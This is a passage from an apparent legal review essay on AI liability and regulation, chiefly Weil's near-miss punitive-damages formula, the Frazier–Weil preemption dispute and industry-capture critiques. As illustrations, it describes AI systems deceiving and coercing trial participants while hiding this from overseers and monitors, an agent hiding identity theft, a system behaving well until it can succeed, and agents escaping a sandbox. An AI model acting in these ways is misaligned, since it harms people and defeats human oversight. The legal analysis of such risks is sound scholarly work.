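Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, thought each of these five strands weak on its own. ChatGPT's popularity may have raised interest in all AI topics, which could hide a diversion from present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before the alarm. The evidence also covers only a short period under a different president. The Trump administration later began dismantling Biden's AI policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation, according to Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating AI*, so concern about extinction does not explain that loss.

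### Where institutions have put their attention

Migineishvili and colleagues also coded all 18 reports that American state AI committees had published and compared them with academic research on AI risks. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61 per cent of the reports and misinformation in 44 per cent. Only 16 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, a subject that appeared in 48 per cent of the academic papers. These figures don't show what the committees would have written if nobody had warned of catastrophe, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings dominated state policy. The reports also suggest that AI's benefits competed with its present harms for attention. The committees discussed benefits in much more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks at all when discussing farming.

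Technical research shows a similar pattern. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. Papers on AI safety, which they define broadly enough to include discrimination, rose from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025. Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the two main topics throughout, alongside false information, while far fewer papers covered malicious use. They did find that researchers neglect some present harms. Only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' minds, such as addiction and lost skills. They suggest five reasons for this neglect, including commercial incentives and the ease of studying other problems, but a preoccupation with catastrophe is not one of them.

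The nearest thing to a comparison of funding is *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, in which Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) compare research on the rights and moral status of machines with research on reducing bias. They found 9,694 publications on the first subject and 8,769 on the second, and they argue that ethicists give too much thought to hypothetical machines while documented injustices go on. But the work on bias had more grants (3,808 against 1,384) and more associated policy documents (902 against 136), so funders and governments were already favouring it. Karthikeyan and Boudourides say they have not shown that one kind of research displaces the other. Their comparison is also an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk, since much of the literature on robot rights is about whether machines can suffer, which Salib and Goldstein leave open in their proposal.

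AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The two fields may therefore not compete for the same people, though they could still compete for the same grants.

### The records that would settle it

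None of these studies measured whether the catastrophic-risk proposals took legislators' time, law faculty posts, grants or law review pages away from work on present harms, and measuring each of these would require separate records.

Some of the data needed to test this exists for legislation. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. A researcher could sort the documents by date and place and check whether coverage of discrimination fell below its earlier trend when coverage of catastrophe rose. The test would be more convincing if it compared states that had debated a bill like SB 1047 with similar states that had not. It would also need committee calendars and failed bills, because enacted laws are weak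 evidence of how legislators spent their time.

Law schools' hiring records would be a fair test of whether work on catastrophic risk displaces work on present harms, because a dean with one opening in technology law faces something close to Häggström's fixed pool. The test would sort ten years of published job advertisements and hiring announcements by subject, and it should include what the new specialists worked on before. Weil came from climate law, so that move took nobody away from studying AI's present harms.

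Grants are harder to assess, because the total matters less than where the money would otherwise have gone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on existential risk. That money was diverted from present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded work on them, and only the donor could say. Law reviews print a limited number of articles a year, but a researcher would need to know which submissions the editors turned down to make room, as well as which articles they published.

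### Would a diversion be wrong?

Even if the records showed a diversion, Calo would still need to show that present harms deserved the attention more. In 2017 Calo objected to "disproportionate" attention, but whether attention is disproportionate depends on the size of the risk, which Calo thought very small. Someone who thinks the risk is large can make the same objection to attention on present harms, since a hearing on biased hiring software also takes time away from preparing for an engineered pandemic. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that smarter machines replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias, though Hinton also wants people to confront bias urgently.

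*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* supports Calo more directly than any count of hearings could. It argues that a concern that attracts this much money and political interest needs an equally strong case, and that one of the two main cases for this concern, the prediction that advanced AI will seek power, is weaker than its supporters think.

Specialists do not agree on an order of priority either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent.

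## Do catastrophic-risk proposals serve the AI industry?

Many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI were building the technology they warned about. In an Undark essay responding to the statement, Calo compared them to Dr. Frankenstein holding the pitchfork and asked why the people creating AI were also raising the alarm about it.

Critics have three suspicions. The first is that talk of extinction puts little burden on AI companies and advertises their products. The second is that companies will accept mild rules as long as they can keep collecting data and the public gets used to it. The third is that rules against catastrophe might become, for example, licences that keep small competitors out or a federal law that displaces stricter state ones. A proposal may deserve one of these complaints but not the others, so each has to be checked against what the proposal would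 require companies to do.

### Cheap alarm and free advertising

Calo offered two possible motives for the industry's signatures. The first was to save money. Reducing the harms that AI already causes takes staff and money that shareholders would rather not provide, while warning the public about a distant threat costs much less. Calo noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff.

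The second motive was publicity. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that AI is very powerful, so a business that hears it may worry mostly about being left behind. Governments may hold back on regulation for fear that China will develop such powerful AI first. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement and warned that the company would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made much the same argument in 2025. It added that warnings of doom had narrowed the debate to whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

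Calo did not accuse the signers of lying, and thought most of them were genuinely worried. A warning can also be true when the people giving it profit from it, as when alarm companies warn about burglars.

The statement Calo was answering contained no specific demands, but Weil's plan would cost developers money and make it risky for them to use warnings about AI as advertising. A negligence plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Weil remarked on the AXRP podcast that Altman talks openly about misaligned AI, so he could hardly claim afterwards that he hadn't foreseen the harm. Weil didn't think this would win a case by itself, because the particular way a system goes wrong would still be hard to predict.

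In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox meant to isolate them from other systems and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026). A company can publish a warning for free, but it may face a claim from an outsider whose network it has damaged. Weil wants to make such claims easier to win.

The laws that legislators have passed fit Calo's suspicion better than Weil's plan does. According to Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act essentially require leading developers to publish safety documents much like those they already produced voluntarily. Complying therefore costs them little. But the laws may be mild more because the industry resisted stronger ones than because reformers wanted mild ones. California enacted SB 53 only after its governor vetoed the more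 demanding SB 1047, and Weil said on the AXRP podcast that many state legislators were afraid to oppose the technology lobby.

The complaint about advertising is harder to dismiss. The AGI forecasts in Salib and Goldstein's article lend academic respectability to what AI companies tell investors. Weil's plan relies less on such forecasts, because a lawsuit starts from an injury that has already happened. But a jury would have to believe that something far worse could have followed before awarding the plan's extra damages for near misses.

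### Mild rules and endless data collection

The privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog has a broader complaint about what companies get away with while lawmakers argue over the future. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), he argues that industry will take everything it can in developing AI and that people will get used to it. The lie in the title is that companies will do this for our benefit.

Hartzog's evidence mostly concerns personal data. In a Consumer Reports study, nearly 48,000 companies had given Facebook data about a single user. People protest each new intrusion and then grudgingly accept it, so public objection does little to prevent further intrusions. Restraint by individual companies doesn't help much either. Google decided that facial recognition was too dangerous to build into its services, but two smaller companies, Clearview AI and PimEyes, went ahead anyway. Hartzog therefore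 wants duties on companies and limits on how they design their products, as well as rules about transparency and consent.

The essay mentions catastrophic risk only in passing. In the introduction, Hartzog calls "techno-doomers" a division of the "AI hype machine" and observes that their warnings don't seem to stop them from building AI as fast as they can. That remark is about people who make AI, not legal scholars, and its footnote cites a newspaper report on the 2023 statement. Hartzog then argues that the same dynamics will operate however AI develops, so the essay's case would be just as strong if the danger of extinction were real.

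Four of the five proposals would do little about the problem Hartzog describes. A company could buy the insurance Weil calls for, build agents that refuse illegal orders, deal fairly with AI systems that own property, and still collect all the data the law allows. The gap is clearest with law-following AI, because an agent that follows the law will harvest someone's photographs if the law lets a company do so. Kolt's principles could in theory reach large-scale surveillance, but only if a regulator chose to treat it as a large-scale harm. Arbel and colleagues come closest to Hartzog's concern, because they count loss of privacy among the risks that justify regulating AI as a technology.

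A proposal can leave a problem alone without serving the people who cause it. Catastrophic-risk proposals would help industry in Hartzog's sense only if lawmakers adopted them in place of limits on data, or if the proposals made the public more relaxed about AI in general. For example, parents who hear that a model has passed a government safety test might accept it more readily in their children's school, even if the test was about biological weapons and nobody looked at what the school does with pupils' records. This is a guess about how people would react, but Hartzog worries about this kind of normalisation.

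### Licences and large companies

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme for AI. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls that economists were less surprised by this than most people. The commentary doesn't doubt that Altman's fears about safety are sincere, but established companies can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups can. If approval costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

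In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, many of them at Stanford, examined whether licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing would work, whatever harm a regulator wants to prevent. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, warns that licensing may not be feasible. It would need a dedicated agency and agreed standards for testing models before release, which could take years to set up. At worst, the brief says, licensing would burden poorer developers, hinder useful safety research and leave a few rich companies with more of the market. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to the other three tools.

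This is a serious objection to licensing, but scholars worried about catastrophe are not especially committed to licensing. Pasquale and Malgieri, who started from a concern with present harms, proposed licences for high-risk AI. Winter and Bullock, who take catastrophe seriously, reject a scheme modelled on drug approval. The objection applies more strongly to the development checks that Arbel and colleagues propose, since large companies can easily bear the cost.

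Weil distrusts letting a regulator make a yes-or-no decision on whether a company may release a model. If licences are required, Weil would have the regulator set the amount of insurance a developer must hold and let insurers decide whether to sell it. On AXRP, Weil described the liability plan as "relatively hostile to the incumbent big players" and contrasted it with licensing, which can reduce competition. Part of the plan's appeal for Weil was that it plainly hurts big technology companies, which makes it a useful reply to people who call AI safety a "psyop" by those companies.

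In the same interview, though, Weil saw a strong case for exempting AI companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, so that they could share alignment research and perhaps agree to slow down. Weil acknowledged that such ideas are generally friendly to incumbents.

The liability plan may also help large AI companies in a way Weil's description omits. A costly rule can still protect a large company if it costs the company's rivals more. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special liability rules for AI favour well-resourced firms over start-ups and nonprofits. Lyons was writing about laws such as Colorado's, not Weil's plan, but compulsory insurance raises the same issue because a start-up with no safety record may struggle to find an insurer.

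Weil's answer on paperwork is that strict liability gives a company no procedures to follow, so a large legal department is less of an advantage than it would be under detailed regulation. Without the insurance requirement, a tiny company could gain an unfair advantage by running large risks and going bankrupt if something went wrong. So the proposal is "hostile to incumbents" in how much they would pay, but whether they would lose ground to smaller competitors depends mostly on what insurers charge.

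Legislators often deal with the problem by exempting small developers, but an exemption generous enough to protect competition could leave a dangerous model unregulated. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a limit that Winter and Bullock think was probably meant to reassure start-ups. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

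LawAI has published a proposal for avoiding this choice, in which a rule would take effect only once AI systems could do the compliance work cheaply, for instance by checking a model for $10,000 or less. Its two writers say they tend to be on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. In their example, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether AI can do the work cheaply enough, and they admit that an administration opposed to regulation could probably delay the rule for a long time.

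### The quarrel over state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing a wide range of AI laws for ten years. Kevin Frazier and Gabriel Weil, who both have ties to the Institute for Law & AI, took opposite sides on it. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, is a past senior fellow at the institute, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. A Lawfare podcast had also introduced him as co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk. Weil is a senior fellow at the institute, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil* page.

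In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 4 June 2025), Frazier argued against state liability rules for AI. Norms around AI were still forming, Frazier wrote, and judges without technical training might steer the technology in unintended ways. Frazier also argued that state attorneys general lacked the expertise to enforce the new bills and that there were too few qualified auditors. More than 1,000 AI bills were under consideration, mostly in the states, and Frazier expected each new law to require more lawyers, which would be harder for small companies because they lack the legal teams that large ones have. Frazier did not oppose all lawsuits, and called the case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot "unquestionably warranted".

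Weil replied eight days later that disagreement about the size of the risk was a reason to use liability, because a legislature has to settle that disagreement before it writes a detailed rule, while a court can wait to see who is harmed. Weil added that ordinary negligence law already varies little from state to state, and defended SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil had helped design. Frazier had criticised the bill for making developers pay even when they had been careful. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal strangers' identities and hides what it is doing. The user is innocent, and under existing law the victims might be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken, but the bill would make the developer pay.

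Frazier and Weil were closer on federal law than their exchange suggests. Frazier wanted Congress to prevent fifty different regimes. Weil saw a case for federal liability rules but objected to the vacuum that a moratorium would leave. An unsigned excerpt on the New York State Senate's page *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* makes the same objection to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which defends the moratorium. The excerpt calls the choice between one federal law and a patchwork of state laws a false one, since there was essentially no lasting federal AI law to choose.

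Only Frazier's position fits the critics' charge. A moratorium with no accompanying federal rule would have freed every AI developer from most state regulation, and Frazier defended the idea again on 30 June. Texas Law's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) summarises that argument as a comparison with the founders' decision to centralise economic regulation. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) recounts that the Senate struck the provision on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1.

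The exchange shows that a professional interest in catastrophic AI risk does not determine a scholar's view of state regulation. Frazier and Weil could agree that AI might be very dangerous and still disagree about which institution to trust and whether to act yet. Anyone who accuses catastrophic-risk scholars of serving industry therefore has to say which scholars they mean. Frazier's argument against state laws was the one that most helped the industry, but it was based partly on the concern that those laws would give the big laboratories an advantage.

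Preemption could also come from a law meant to prevent catastrophe. Weil pointed to nuclear power, where government relies mainly on detailed regulation, liability does little to change how operators behave, and subsidies help make their insurance affordable. If Congress passed a safety statute for AI, a court might decide that it displaced state lawsuits, as happened in a suit against Honda over airbags. Weil therefore wants any such statute to include a savings clause preserving those lawsuits. Pressure for a national rule continues. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aiming at a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of a nationwide framework, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026).

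### Radical optionality

Winter directs LawAI and is one of the four scholars who proposed law-following AI. Bullock is a senior research fellow at LawAI. In their April 2026 essay, they propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate it later. They assume that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that government will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

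Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are about information and staff. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report others to government in confidence. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Governments would test models, set security standards and hire far more experts. Winter and Bullock also called the 2025 moratorium ill-advised, for much the same reason as Weil. They would let Congress displace state laws one subject at a time. For example, a single bill could replace state transparency rules with federal ones.

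Of all the proposals, this one looks most like what Calo predicted. Winter and Bullock say that their measures would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear the cost. They hold up as a model a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, which would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea. The plan to hire more experts from the companies also carries a risk. People who have worked at a laboratory know which questions to ask, but they may see its problems the way its staff do, and may hope to go back.

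Winter and Bullock can reasonably answer that a rule isn't bad just because companies can tolerate it, and that governments that know little about the technology tend to write poor rules. They expect stronger regulation if dangerous systems appear, and suggest rules that would take effect automatically after a defined event. LawAI has since asked for more. After the Hugging Face breach, its head of American policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents, with powers to investigate them.

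The weak point is the promise to regulate later. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, to show how hard it would have been to undo a moratorium. But the same figure makes it doubtful that Congress would act quickly once stricter rules were needed. Unless legislators pass the conditional rules now, companies are certain to get light regulation and may never face the stricter kind.

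No established scholar of technology or tort law appears to have published a reply to the essay. Friendlier audiences have discussed it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and visiting fellow at LawAI, interviewed Winter and Bullock on a podcast (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*). Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, presented the idea as a third way between regulating and not regulating. A critic might point out that this endorsement came from the co-founder of an AI company. Hartzog and colleagues, who want lawmakers to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all, would probably consider most of the list half measures.

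## What do tort scholars make of the liability proposals?

Of the five proposals, Weil's gives tort scholars the most to analyze because it uses tools they have studied for decades. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages all have long histories in accident law, though Weil would use punitive damages in a new way.

### Paying for a near miss

Ordinary damages give a company a reason to prevent injuries, but only up to the amount it can pay. On AXRP, Weil estimated that liability insurance tops out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs of a safety rule, so the largest policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. A system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer before the families had collected their damages, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil uses the term "uninsurable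 risk" for the risk of harm that no defendant or insurer could pay for.

The article sets the threshold for uninsurable harm at $1 trillion. In the interview, Weil suggested that courts start with a much lower figure and let companies prove that it should be higher. A developer that had bought $100 billion of cover would owe ordinary damages up to that sum, and only the risk of greater harm would count towards punitive damages.

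Weil would have courts award punitive damages for that greater risk in smaller cases that point to it. The 2024 Lawfare reply gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

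Weil set out the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that asked AI researchers for help with the measurements. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning the cost of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct is expected to cause, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm.

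EP is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the company takes precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. The ratio directs more of the money to injuries whose prevention would also do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A patient the system injured because of a typing error in a database would receive less than a patient it deceived, since fixing the typing error does nothing to make the system honest.

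An example with invented figures shows how large the awards could be. Suppose a developer releases a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The system then causes ten accidents of $10 million each, and each leads to a lawsuit. If all ten accidents have the same elasticity, each plaintiff receives $8 billion in punitive damages, 800 times the actual loss. If five have an elasticity of 0.9 and five have 0.1, the average is 0.5, so each plaintiff in the first group receives $14.4 billion and each in the second receives $1.6 billion, which still adds up to $80 billion.

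Under this rule, preventing only small accidents would reduce a company's ordinary damages, but the remaining plaintiffs would share the same $80 billion. To reduce that sum, the company would have to lower the risk of catastrophe or prevent every accident that could lead to a lawsuit.

That exception exposes a problem with CT. Weil defines CT as expected harm but proposes to measure it as the harm the system has actually done, because the company will presumably withdraw a system once it has misbehaved. The two figures differ whenever a near miss is uncertain. Suppose the failure in the clinical trial had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. When deciding whether to release the system, the developer faces a one-in-ten chance of paying $2 billion, an expected charge of $200 million, which is a tenth of what the risk warrants. To correct for this, the jury would have to award $200 million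 to each participant, or $20 billion in all, which is twice the largest insurance policy Weil knew of. Rarer near misses would require even larger awards, bringing the plan closer to the problem it was supposed to solve.

### Putting a number on N

Weil suggests that juries estimate N with the help of model evaluations. Testers would list specific ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a lower bound, since no list would be complete. The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have thought at training or release. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let the jury choose one within the reasonable range.

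Most of the award would depend on the least certain probability. In one example on AXRP, Weil combines a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths with a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk would add $1 billion to the award and the second $80 billion. An expert witness who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million would therefore reduce the award by almost nine-tenths, and nobody could show from past cases that the witness was wrong.

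Weil answers that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because a company responds to the payment it expects on average. He adds that regulators also have to judge how large the risk is, and have to do so before any system has failed in a revealing way. That is fair, but a jury has to settle on a figure, while a regulator can require a safety test without one. A company that faces only one or two such verdicts also can't count on the errors averaging out.

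### The constitutional ceiling

Existing law is far from allowing such awards, and Weil calls the barriers "formidable". One is that plaintiffs must prove malice or recklessness, which they could seldom do after an AI accident. State courts made that rule, and either they or legislatures could change it. Some legislators are willing to attach punitive damages to AI injuries. A 2025 Michigan bill listed by Ramakrishnan would provide for them when companion chatbots harm minors, though only for harm that someone has already suffered.

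Legislation cannot so easily remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a Utah award of $145 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensation against an insurer that had treated a policyholder in bad faith. The justices wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. They were also not persuaded that the award should be large because the company would rarely be caught, an argument similar to Weil's. At nine to one, the ten plaintiffs in the illustration could together collect $900 million, about 1 per cent of the $80 billion.

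The Court left room to exceed the limit when outrageous conduct causes only a small financial loss. Later in 2003, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of 37 times the compensation for two guests whom a motel had knowingly put in a room with bedbugs. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more than it did. TXO is the nearest precedent for making a company pay for harm that never happened.

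But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of $10 to an individual plaintiff, so nearly all of Weil's N is potential harm to other people. A state court could not adopt the formula unless the Supreme Court changed its position. A legislature might do better to collect the money as a civil penalty payable to the state, but that would be closer to a regulatory fine than a tort remedy.

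Tort law also undervalues death for Weil's purposes. On AXRP he explained that awards tend to fall below the figures regulators use, largely because courts don't count what the victim's life was worth to the victim. He would like to fix this anyway. Until then, N would be too low even if the jury got every probability right.

Foreseeability can be an obstacle for plaintiffs before a court considers damages. Weil thinks a company's public warnings about misaligned AI would help a plaintiff but not win the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such warnings would also make many forms of misuse foreseeable, so a developer could not just blame the terrorist or the hacker. They add that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they only mean that liability would be unfair, and that some have shielded gun makers from suits over entirely foreseeable misuse. On strict liability, they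 think developing frontier AI could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually refuse to apply the doctrine to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object.

### Why scholars resist damages that only deter

Weil's plan assumes an economic view of tort law, in which damages are a price that makes companies take account of the harm they do to others. Scholars who hold this view have long complained that the malice requirement makes no sense, since careless companies can be underdeterred too.

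Many tort scholars think damages are for addressing a wrong that one person has done to another. On the theory of corrective justice, the wrongdoer has a duty to the victim to repair the wrong, and the court enforces that duty. John Goldberg and Ben Zipursky hold a related view, known as civil recourse, in which tort law gives victims a way to hold the wrongdoer to account. These scholars already find punitive damages hard to explain. In *Reconciling Punitive Damages with Tort Law's Normative Framework*, a student note in the *Yale Law Journal*, Nezar (2011) observed that corrective justice had never satisfactorily explained them and proposed an explanation based on accountability.

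Weil's punitive damages are harder to justify than the ordinary kind, which at least responds to outrageous treatment of the person suing. Under Weil's plan, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could owe them, and the amount would depend on a danger that the plaintiff shared with everyone else on Earth. The participant in the drug trial has a strong claim to compensation for being deceived, but it is much less obvious why that person should receive another $20 million for a risk to humanity while the rest of humanity receives nothing.

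Catherine Sharkey, who wrote about punitive damages long before she wrote about AI, has worked on part of this problem. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) distinguished punitive damages as retribution for harm to an individual from punitive damages as deterrence of harm to society, and examined the windfall that the deterrent view gives to plaintiffs. A later chapter, *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021), proposed paying such damages into funds set up by legislatures, courts or the parties to a settlement. Weil's original draft similarly would divert punitive damages to an AI safety fund, but only a portion of them, because somebody still needs a reason to bring the lawsuit and prove the risk.

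A fund would remove much of the windfall, but companies could still object that a careful developer has done nothing that deserves punishment. Unlike Sharkey's societal damages, which cover harm a defendant has actually done to people who aren't parties to the case, Weil's cover harm that nobody has suffered.

Ramakrishnan, who belongs to the opposing camp, has argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that justice between the two parties is at the core of tort doctrine. Yet in a footnote to the 2026 article he writes that when tort law governs gigantic risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and preserving benefits may plausibly far outweigh the claims of the individual litigants. A scholar who accepts that gives up the main objection of principle to Weil's plan and has to argue instead about whether it would work.

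### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues had written, on those practical grounds, that they would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one. They saw advantages in tort law, since courts can respond to new facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and a company would find it harder to capture fifty state court systems than one regulator. But they thought tort law poorly suited to very large harms, because judges sometimes find reasons to limit "enormous" liability and a company cannot pay more than it has.

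They also described a version of the winner's curse. If five companies could each release an equally dangerous system, and each made its own estimate of the danger, the first to release would tend to be the one that most underestimated it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that doesn't believe it will cause the harm, while a safety rule restrains the company whatever it believes.

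Weil agreed that existing tort law falls short on very large harms, and proposed the near-miss awards as the fix. He added that regulators can require companies to follow known safety practices but cannot easily make them look for new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. He rejected the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. The act capped the liability of nuclear power companies and made them insure up to the cap, and Van der Merwe and colleagues had cited it as an example of how statutes can reshape liability. Weil thought such a bargain might make sense for an industry whose plants the government knows how to regulate, but for AI it would leave the public bearing the risk he wants developers to bear.

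Weil's answer to the winner's curse was compulsory insurance, with the required coverage growing with a system's dangerous abilities. A reckless company would then have to convince a more cautious insurer before releasing a system. Weil admitted that this was "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. He also wanted legislatures to act first, because companies need to know the rule before they decide what to build.

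By then the two sides were closer than their essays' titles suggest. Both wanted legislation, and both wanted dangerous systems to need approval before release, but they disagreed about whether an agency or an insurer should give it. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that insurers could fill this role, since they usually insist on a cap and may be unable to price such a large and uncertain risk. If that is right, Weil's requirement would amount to a ban for any company without enough capital to insure itself, and the insurer's judgment of the system's safety would hardly matter.

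Several states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, on the theory that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment. Sharkey lists insurability among the questions that would have to be reopened if punitive damages became societal damages. Unless the law changed, insurers in those states would have no financial reason to care about the uninsurable risk that Weil most wants them to watch.

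Weil (2024) acknowledged other limits in *The limits of liability*, written for the Institute for Law & AI the same month. A foreign developer may have few assets for an American court to seize, and the law shields many governments from lawsuits. He thought something like law-following AI would probably be needed to restrain officials, since they respond more to politics than to damages. Liability also does little to pay for safety research, because competitors can copy the results for free. In the Lawfare reply, he wrote that Meta could plausibly be liable if it released a model openly and a terrorist used it to build a bioweapon. But if the release helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI then hurried and caused an accident, no court would hold Meta liable because the harm would be too remote.

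The most serious limit is that some catastrophes may give no warning. Weil acknowledged that if near misses are unlikely, companies can rationally ignore the awards, though he saw no strong reason to think they would be. The likelihood of near misses probably varies with the kind of disaster. Terrorists often fail, and a botched attack with an AI-designed pathogen would leave victims who could sue. A misaligned system clever enough to behave well until it could succeed would leave no such victims beforehand, and that is one of the scenarios behind the fear of extinction. The formula would set the highest damages for that risk, but courts might never have a case in which to award them.

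### Negligence, with additions

Weil was not the first or only scholar to want strict liability for catastrophic AI. Ramakrishnan also cites Renee Henson's 2024 article in the *Temple Law Review*, which defended it under the same doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan accepts Weil and Henson's premise that the risks may be enormous, but prefers to build on negligence, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

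His main argument against strict liability is that it can deter a developer from releasing a model that would benefit society, because the developer captures only some of the benefits. Suppose a company has built a model that finds flaws in software. Releasing it would earn the company $1 billion and save hospitals and banks another $5 billion, none of which would go to the company. Criminals would also use the model and do $2 billion of damage. Society would be $4 billion better off with the release, but under strict liability for misuse the company would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, the company would pay only if the release or the safeguards were unreasonable, and a jury could take the benefits to hospitals and banks into account.

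Weil had replied to this kind of argument in 2024. If AI produces benefits that companies can't charge for, he wrote, the government should subsidise those benefits directly, as it already does with billions of dollars of grants and tax credits, because excusing companies from paying for harm rewards the dangerous ones as well as the useful ones. That is right in theory, but someone would have to identify the useful models and estimate their value, and Weil's main complaint about regulators is that they know too little to make such judgments. Ramakrishnan's argument is strong for defensive software but much weaker for a system with an appreciable chance of causing a pandemic, where few benefits could outweigh the risk.

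Weil favours strict liability partly because victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan would address this problem with what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help the victims in Weil's example of an AI agent that steals strangers' identities to start a business, though the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

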